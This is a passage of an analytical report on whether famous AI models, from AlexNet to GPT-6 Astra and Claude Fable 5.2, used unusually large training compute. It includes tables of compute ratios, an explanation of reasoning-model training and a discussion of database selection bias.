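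Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". On this view, xAI used more chips to make up for its competitors' better algorithms. That would explain why Grok 4 was the largest known training run but only about level with its rivals. It would also mean that the extra compute helped, because xAI would have been behind without it. Nobody outside xAI can test this, because doing so would require a smaller Grok 4 trained in the same way.

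The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Llama 4 Behemoth amid internal doubts about whether it had improved enough. Meta had not released it by the end of that year. Epoch AI concluded from the published benchmarks that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best competing models.

Despite its name, Llama 4 Behemoth was only a small step up in compute. Its training run used 5.2e25 FLOP, 1.4 times what Meta had used for Llama 3.1-405B the year before, a smaller increase than Megatron-Turing NLG's over GPT-3. Its total of nearly two trillion parameters attracted more attention than its compute, as had happened with the mixture-of-experts models of 2021. People often list Behemoth with GPT-4.5 as a giant run that failed, but its disappointing result is very weak evidence of what a large increase in compute would have done.

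### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it very likely took less compute to train. Every earlier numbered GPT model had used more than its predecessor. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either total, so this is an inference, though a fairly detailed one.

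Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made it possible to put much more compute into post-training and get a good return. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. It illustrates this with round numbers:

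| Approach | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Reasoning training requires many experiments in which the model works through large numbers of tasks, and this is slower and more expensive with a bigger model. Suitable tasks and data also take time to create. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at it.

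A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. The overall argument is plausible and fits what OpenAI did, but it explains the choice after the fact. Epoch AI's evidence for the tenfold saving also comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

GPT-5's final training run may have been smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the whole project probably used at least as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, which training compute figures leave out. The figures are also ambiguous when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The answer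 could change which of two models counts as having the larger training run.

GPT-5 was part of a wider change in which the models trained with the most compute no longer reliably had the best results. Epoch AI finds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which comes to more than fiftyfold over the same period.

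### A shortage of chips

Hardware limits also held back the largest runs. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so a GPT-5 on the same pattern would have needed at least 1e27 FLOP. You estimates that such a run takes 200,000 GPUs or more. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months to complete it. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to run ChatGPT and experiments. You told Transformer that committing so many to a single run "would be pretty irresponsible".

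The old pattern of a hundredfold increase every two years was never sustainable, because it required compute to grow tenfold each year, while the frontier trend is 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4, so on trend it would have had only 28 to 48 times GPT-4's compute, and the hundredfold increase that people expected would have made it an outlier.

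Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that developers would resume scaling pretraining once the returns to reasoning training fell to a similar level. Epoch AI agreed. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning would soon take up a large share of total training compute, and Epoch AI thought such growth couldn't last much more than a year. After that, further progress would require larger training runs overall.

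Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of good data or training tasks could prevent this. Epoch AI researcher Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's overview still listed Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. Public estimates can't yet show whether the forecast was right, because there may be a larger run that no one outside the company can measure.

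## Reasoning models, from o1 to the frontier of 2026

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and published test results for the full o1, which followed in December. Both models could solve hard mathematics problems that GPT-4o usually got wrong, and neither appears to have needed an unusually large training run. They also used far more compute than GPT-4o to answer each question, but a database of training compute doesn't include that compute.

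### Training on checked answers

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1. The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt is a long chain of thought followed by an answer. DeepSeek used 16 attempts.
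2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, r. In the simplest case, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt gets a score that compares it with the others: A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely, and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but DeepSeek's model began to write longer chains and check its own work because chains like that ended in a right answer more often. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

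This training may create new abilities, or it may mostly make existing ones reliable. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* leans towards the second view. It cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Models with reasoning training scored higher when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64, so training could make it much more reliable without adding any ability.

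The experiment covered only 150 to 450 training steps, and according to the post, much longer training might create new abilities, as it did for AlphaZero. Better reliability helps anyone who needs the right answer the first time, whether or not the training creates new abilities. The dispute matters more for explaining the jump, because if reasoning training mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining, o1's gains are partly due to compute that OpenAI had already used to train the underlying model.

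### o1 against GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compares the models on one attempt per question. Scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, where the score is a rating of the kind given to competitive programmers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH (competition-style mathematics) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
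| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. MMLU scores had little room left to improve. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

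If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, o1's training compute was at most about 6.5e25 FLOP, less than half the September 2024 trend value of 1.6e26 to 2.2e26 FLOP.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. One shows accuracy rising as reinforcement learning continues, and the other shows it rising as the model uses more compute on each answer. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis and the points lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so the charts don't show how much compute o1 used for reinforcement learning or for each answer.

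Other results in the same post show how much the compute spent on answering can matter. With the same training compute, o1 scored 74 percent on AIME when it made one attempt per problem, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring model picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 500-token reply takes about 3.7e13 FLOP and a 10,000-token chain of thought takes about 7.4e14. A thousand attempts of that length at one problem would take 7.4e17 FLOP, more than the whole training run of AlexNet.

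Use of these models is also growing. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

### DeepSeek-R1, the case with published numbers

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, and published the figures needed to estimate its compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

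training compute ≈ 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

The hardware figures are consistent with that amount of computation. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s, which would have had to run at about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, within the usual range for large runs. V3 therefore used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

Reasoning training added little to this. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, put its cost at $294,000 for about 147,000 chip-hours. All of V3's training took 2.79 million chip-hours, so R1 needed about 5 percent more. If the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining, reasoning training used 1.8e23 FLOP, bringing the total to 3.5e24. The true total is probably slightly lower, because chips are usually less efficient when a model generates text.

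DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent according to the January 2025 preprint, or to 77.9 percent according to the paper published that September. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning on written examples to make R1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for o1 and 39.2 percent for V3.

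Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and took about 130 times as much compute. R1's compute was 75 to 110 times below the frontier trend, so it would have failed every compute test used here. But it plainly passes the recognition test. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Much of that alarm was about cheap Chinese competition, though, and investors might have reacted less to the same model from an American company.

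The 130-fold ratio needs qualification. DeepSeek's reported costs leave out earlier research and trial runs. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would mean that some of the compute behind R1 counts towards OpenAI's total. DeepSeek's researchers denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained text generated by OpenAI's models. R1, like the programs that copied AlphaGo Zero, also came after another lab had shown that the approach worked.

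Copying the ability into smaller models was even cheaper. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on examples generated with R1, and the model scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The same model scored only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

AIME is one narrow test, and reasoning models are unusually good at it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

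expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI fits all the C, D and a values together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

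Epoch AI refits everything as new results arrive, so a model's score can change between editions. The scores below all come from one edition, with data up to December 2025. The compute figures are the estimates given earlier.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 1e25 to 5e25 | 128.9 (119.4 to 131.7) |
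| o1-preview | September 2024 | not disclosed | 135.2 (129.7 to 139.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | at most about 6.5e25 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 3.5e24 | 139.3 (135.2 to 141.2) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 138.7 (134.5 to 140.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

OpenAI's scores rose by about six points from GPT-4o to o1-preview and by another seven to o1. The step to o1-preview looks smaller when compared with the best earlier score from any company, the 132.3 of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best score had risen by 5.5 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that pace it would have gained about 3 more points by o1's release, but it gained 10. o1 therefore passes the benchmark test for a capability jump, and this result doesn't depend on mathematics alone.

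R1 and Grok 3 have almost the same score, although Grok 3 used 130 times as much compute. The comparison is slightly unfair to Grok 3, because its score is for a version that didn't reason before answering. Still, it shows how much a small amount of the right training can make up for a much smaller pretraining run.

The best ECI score has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch AI says this "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning, and notes that METR's time horizons also began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. April was five months before o1-preview became available, but the estimated date of a break in a noisy series can easily be off by several months, and models without reasoning training were improving that spring too. The frontier has since risen more than twice as fast as models without that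 training, so reasoning probably explains much of the speedup.

The growth of the largest training runs explains the acceleration less well. No known run exceeded Gemini Ultra's compute between December 2023 and February 2025, and the acceleration began in the middle of that period.

### The records of late 2026

ECI records have become frequent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year and o1 for just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. Each new record is usually only slightly higher than the last, so it is harder to identify any single model as a jump.

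GPT-6 Astra took the record in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Its lead came from mathematics. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that this is above what the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. The same edition gives Astra 169, so the new record was 5 points higher. Lee's older figure for Astra would make the gap 8 points, because Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, but it moved Astra's by three,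 which is more than Astra's original lead over Fable 5.1.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained about 2.6 points in the nine and a half weeks between the two releases. Fable 5.2 gained nearly twice that. This jump may be the start of faster progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point, and that with so many new models, some will score above the trend line by chance.

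One possible cause of faster progress is that AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which had access to unpublished information. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI systems probably accounted for most of the speedup. The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic also redacted some of the key findings, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. If METR is right, much of the compute behind the newest models was used to run other AI systems, and training-compute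 figures don't include it.

### How large was GPT-6 Astra's training run?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed the training compute of its record-setting model, and there is no well-supported public estimate in FLOP. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's parameter count either. The reference page *GPT 6* offers figures for parameters and training tokens only to institutional clients. So the compute tests can't show whether these two jumps came with unusually large training runs.

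OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI correctly predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5.

The number of chips is fairly well established at 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives that figure in its headline but interprets the post by Nvidia's chief executive as referring to 100,000 server racks. The figure must refer to GPUs, because each rack holds 72 of them and 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimated in 2025 that about 3.7 million such GPUs would match nearly all the AI chips then in use.

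The length of the run is much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without citing a source, while *GPT 6* dates pretraining from about January to July 2026, or roughly 180 days. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the peak speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2.5e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and they are about twice as fast in 8-bit. The hardware formula therefore gives a wide range of estimates for 100,000 chips. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4 gives a trend value of 2.5e27 to 5.3e27 FLOP for September 2026.

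| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 | Relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 30% utilisation, 16-bit | 5.8e26 | 1.2× | 0.1 to 0.2× |
| 120 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.0e27 | 2× | 0.2 to 0.4× |
| 180 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.6e27 | 3× | 0.3 to 0.6× |
| 180 days, 50% utilisation, 8-bit | 3.9e27 | 8× | 0.7 to 1.6× |

Astra was probably a record run, since even the lowest of these figures is slightly above the estimate for Grok 4, the largest earlier run known. It was probably not an outlier, because only the most generous assumptions put it above the trend. This rough calculation assumes that all the chips worked on the final run the whole time, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work without saying how much compute each took. According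 to Axios, other OpenAI models also played a significant part in supervising the training, and it isn't clear whether their compute should count.

Epoch AI would surely label an estimate of Astra's training compute "speculative", as it does when a developer's statements, such as "months" of training, fit a wide range of values. The margin of error would be too wide to tell whether the run was well below trend or far above it.

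### Cost, power and price as substitutes

Published costs are often not independent evidence of a run's size. Infobae reports that Astra's training cost between $500 million and $1 billion, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Running 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at the lower price would cost $540 million, and running them for 120 days at the higher price would cost $1.01 billion. These figures roughly match the reported range because the cost estimate is calculated from the same guess about chips and time.

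Electricity use is harder to hide than a training run, so some analysts estimate a company's compute from its power capacity. The forum writer Vladimir_Nesov puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and thinks it could exceed 4 gigawatts a year later. Infobae assumes 140 kilowatts per rack, plus 50 percent for cooling and other systems, or about 2.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Astra's 100,000 GPUs needed about 0.3 gigawatts, 15 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2026. Assuming that all of OpenAI's capacity went into one run would therefore overestimate Astra's compute almost sevenfold. Vladimir_Nesov partly accounts for this, noting that OpenAI may use more of its capacity to serve customers than Anthropic does.

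Capacity is more useful for judging when a run of a given size becomes possible. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that OpenAI's Texas site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of about 4e27 FLOP. OpenAI used about a quarter as many chips for Astra. According to Infobae, Nvidia's chief executive expects the next model to use 400,000, but he gave no date.

A model's price is public from the day it is released, and larger models usually cost more to run. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher price is consistent with a larger model, but OpenAI could also have charged more because the model was better. Price depends more on active parameters than on the length of training, so a small model with a very long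 training run, such as Meena, would have a low price.

Newer hardware weakens the link further. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, and that a model with 240 trillion could sell in 2028 for only 1.4 times the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and still earn a 70 percent gross margin. The forecast is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, model size could increase 24-fold with only a modest rise in price. The title refers to a guess that Anthropic built Opus 4.8 on the same pretrained model as Opus 4.0. If that is correct, a new version number does not necessarily mean a new pretraining run.

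Price is nearly the only clue to the size of Claude Fable 5.2's training run, and it is misleading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The lower price suggests a smaller model than its predecessor, but Fable 5.2 set the highest ECI score so far.

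## What the cases show together

Whether celebrated results coincide with unusual training compute depends mostly on the comparison group. Most of the famous language models used at least ten times as much compute as a typical notable model of their date, but very few stand out from the largest runs of their time.

The table gives the test results for 16 cases. "Typical" compares a model with the trend for all notable models. "Frontier" compares models up to 2020 with the 2022 line for large-scale models. It compares later models with growth of 4 to 5 times a year from earlier record runs. The last column shows when outsiders could first estimate the compute, relative to the release or the famous result.

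| Case | Typical | Frontier | Overall record | Field record | Benchmark gain | Recognised | Compute known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 120× | no line | 8× | 80× | yes | yes | with |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 600× | 0.3× | 5× | 5× | yes | yes | after |
| AlphaGo Master and Zero (2017) | 10,000× | 12× | 22× | 22× | partly | yes | after Master, with Zero |
| Meena (2020) | 35× | 0.7× | 0.4 to 0.7× | 3× | unclear | no | with |
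| GPT-3 (2020) | 60× | 1.6× | 1 to 2× | 3× | on some tests | yes | with |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 0.6× | 0.02× | 0.01× | 11× | yes | yes | with or soon after |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 23× | 0.3 to 0.5× | 2.3× | 2.3× | no | no | with |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 8× | 0.1× | 0.6× | 0.6× | yes | by researchers | with |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 13× | 0.2 to 0.3× | 1× | 1× | no | yes | after |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 60× | 0.8 to 1.5× | 8× | 8× | yes | yes | after |
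| o1 (2024) | at most 23× | at most 0.4× | at most 1.3× | at most 1.3× | yes | yes | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.8× | 0.01× | 0.07× | 0.07× | no | yes | mostly before |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 90× | 1.0 to 1.6× | 9× | 9× | no | no | with |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 40× | 0.4 to 0.7× | 0.4× | 0.4× | no | no | after |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 8× | 0.1× | 0.1× | 0.1× | no | no | with |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 50× | 0.6 to 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.1× | on some tests | no | after |

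The ChatGPT row uses the compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind it, which Epoch AI now estimates was trained with 2.6e24 FLOP. ChatGPT fails the benchmark test because Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored higher on MMLU, and R1 fails it because o1 came first. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are missing because their developers haven't disclosed enough to fill in the compute columns.

R1 is the only case where most of the compute was publicly known before the jump, because DeepSeek had described the underlying model a month earlier.

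### Sorting the cases

In the next table, a model is an outlier if its ratio is 10 or more, and a case is a jump if informed people recognised it as one.

| Compared with | Outlier with jump | Outlier without jump | Jump without outlier | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical notable models | AlexNet, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and Zero, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, perhaps o1 | Meena, Megatron-Turing NLG, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 | AlphaFold 2, Chinchilla, R1 | Behemoth |
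| The frontier trend (AlexNet has none) | AlphaGo Master and Zero | none | AlphaGo Lee, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, Chinchilla, ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, R1 | Meena, Megatron-Turing NLG, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Behemoth, Grok 4 |
| The largest earlier run in the same field | AlexNet, AlphaGo Master and Zero, AlphaFold 2 | none | AlphaGo Lee, GPT-3, Chinchilla, ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, R1 | Meena, Megatron-Turing NLG, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Behemoth, Grok 4 |

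Of the 12 cases that were outliers compared with typical models, 7 came with a jump, as did 3 of the other 4 cases. We can't treat these as success rates, because we included the cases for being famous or disappointing.

Only AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are outliers when measured against the frontier trend, and Master is just 12 times above the trend line, which the two programs helped to raise. By that measure, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were jumps in capability that used ordinary amounts of compute, while Megatron-Turing NLG, GPT-4.5 and both Grok models were ordinary-sized training runs with disappointing results.

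The field comparison appears to give the most support to the idea that outliers bring jumps, since all three of its outliers did. But this result is fragile because it depends on the cut-off and on which models are included. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 would add GPT-4, which brought a jump, and Grok 3, which didn't. Including the protein model ProtT5-XXL would add another outlier without a jump.

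### How revisions to the database change the results

Some of these results also depend on which edition of the database is used. Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025, published with its data on training cluster sizes, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20 FLOP. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues put both above 1e23 FLOP.

The table gives no reason for the change, but the new entry probably leaves out the compute used to generate the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Generating those games took nearly 500 times as much compute as learning from them. If the total was 3e23 FLOP, the learning took about 6e20, which is almost exactly the new figure.

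On the new figures, AlphaGo Zero used a tenth as much compute as Google's 2016 translation system and a third as much as AlphaGo Lee. It would be only about 13 times above the trend for typical models and unremarkable on both record tests. The older figure is better here because it counts the self-play games, and AlphaGo Zero couldn't have been trained without them. But someone who looks for outliers in the downloaded table won't find AlphaGo Zero, the clearest and most famous outlier in the history of AI.

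AlexNet's status also changes. At 4.7e17 FLOP, it sets no record in the present table, either overall or in vision, because the table includes the Google network that learned from YouTube images, at 6.0e17, and a 2007 language model called SB-LM, at 1.4e18.

Megatron-Turing NLG's record is also in doubt. The table lists Google's FLAN 137B, from a month earlier, at 2.0e24 FLOP, more than twice Megatron-Turing NLG's figure. FLAN is a fine-tuned version of the base model for Google's chatbot LaMDA, which the table lists at 3.6e23. Fine-tuning can't account for a nearly sixfold difference, so at least one of those entries is probably wrong.

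GPT-3 is the only landmark whose compute ranking improves when AlphaGo Zero is excluded. The largest earlier runs are then Meena and AlphaStar, both at 1.1e23 FLOP. GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much, so it probably set a record.

### Counting beyond the chosen cases

A fairer test is to start with the large runs and count how many became jumps. Sevilla and colleagues classed 20 models from 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, but their paper doesn't name them. It names only 13 borderline models.

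One substitute is to rank the models from September 2015 to mid-February 2022 in Epoch AI's current table by how far their training compute lies above the 2022 trend line for all models. About 200 of them have compute estimates. The top 20 used between 12 and more than 300 times the trend value. This ranking doesn't reproduce the original list, because the database has grown and the original used z-scores instead of distances from a line. But it picks out similar models, including seven of the paper's 13 borderline models in the top 32.

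| Verdict | The 20 models furthest above the trend |
|---|---|
| Remembered as jumps | AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, GPT-3 |
| Arguable | Google's 2016 translation system, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, T5-11B |
| Not remembered as jumps | Inception v3, Xception, NASv3, JFT, ResNeXt-101, Megatron-BERT, Noisy Student, Meena, Jurassic-1, FLAN 137B, Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher, ERNIE 3.0 Titan |

These verdicts are judgements, and other people would classify a model or two differently. Gopher, for example, was clearly better than GPT-3 on some tests, but few people outside the field heard of it. The strict count includes only the models in the first row, and the generous count adds the arguable ones. Sevilla and colleagues' looser thresholds of 0.6 and 0.54 gave groups of 26 and 32 models, so the next table extends the ranking to the same sizes.

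| Models counted | Strict count | Generous count | Strict count with the older figures for AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) | 5 (25%) |
| Top 26 | 3 (12%) | 8 (31%) | 5 (19%) |
| Top 32 | 4 (13%) | 10 (31%) | 5 (16%) |

Only one of the six models that the first extension adds is an arguable jump. It is a 2017 OpenAI program that played one-on-one Dota 2. The next six include the poker program Libratus, which is also an arguable jump, and AlphaGo Zero, which ranks 30th on its new figure.

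Most models far above the trend were therefore not jumps by any of these counts. The samples are too small for a much more precise conclusion. For 3 successes out of 20, a 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 38 percent, and even that interval treats AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee as independent, although they were versions of one program. These cases cannot show whether a looser threshold really lowers the success rate.

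Compute looks more closely linked to jumps when the top 20 models are compared with the other 180 or so. Among those others, the strict count finds three jumps: AlphaFold 2 and, on the new figures, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. A generous count would add about a dozen, including the original transformer, BERT, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and DALL-E. Jumps make up roughly 2 to 8 percent of this group, compared with 15 to 35 percent of the top 20. Models far above the trend were about four to nine times as likely as other notable models to be remembered as jumps, though most were not.

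### The missing failures

All of these percentages leave out runs that never entered the database. Sevilla and colleagues chose papers for the original dataset mainly for advancing the state of the art, so a very large run that achieved nothing would generally not have qualified. They also warn that the data favour academic publications and that companies may not publish their largest models.

Later searches were broader but still selected models partly for their success. Rahman and colleagues looked at the best model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results, reasoning that models trained with the most compute tend to perform best. They also checked every model with at least a billion parameters in a large public collection, which would catch some disappointing ones. They found 81 models above 1e23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold but had too little published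 detail to confirm it. They sometimes used the models' capabilities to narrow down the uncertain group. They say they don't know how many large models companies have trained without announcing them.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose developers make 100 giant training runs and 10,000 ordinary ones:

| | Runs made | Jumps | Other runs that enter the database | True success rate | Rate in the database |
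|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant runs | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| Ordinary runs | 10,000 | 20 | 380 | 0.2% | 5% |

The database contains every jump but only some of the other runs, so both success rates calculated from it are too high. A researcher using the database would think that a third of giant runs succeed, when only a tenth do.

Selection can also make the advantage of giant runs look smaller than it is. In the example, a giant run is actually 50 times as likely to produce a jump as an ordinary one, but appears only about 7 times as likely in the database because ordinary failures are even less likely to be recorded than giant ones. Epoch AI's current cost criterion makes the same distortion more likely in the real data, because it includes expensive failures but not cheap ones.

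So the 15 to 35 percent for the top 20 is probably too high as a success rate. The fourfold to ninefold advantage over ordinary models could be too high or too low.

### Three explanations for the matches

If compute outliers really do bring jumps more often than other models, there are at least three possible reasons, and they imply different things about what would have happened with a smaller budget.

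The simplest explanation is that the extra compute caused the jump. In that case, the same method with much less compute should do much worse. GPT-3 provides the best evidence, because it mostly succeeded at three-digit addition while smaller versions of the same design mostly failed. GPT-4 also fits, since OpenAI predicted its loss from smaller models trained in the same way. AlphaGo Zero fits less well, because its three-day version used much less compute and was already far stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

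Developers may instead have spent heavily on methods that already worked. If so, the success, or at least strong evidence of it, should come before the largest run. AlphaGo matches this closely, because the victories over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol came before AlphaGo Master. DeepMind also increased its compute for protein folding 30-fold after the first AlphaFold had won its contest, and OpenAI had published its scaling laws months before GPT-3. This explanation and the first can both be true. A developer who sees that a method improves with scale has a good reason to buy more compute, which then produces a real improvement. AlexNet is the main exception, since its creators had no earlier success of that kind on ImageNet.

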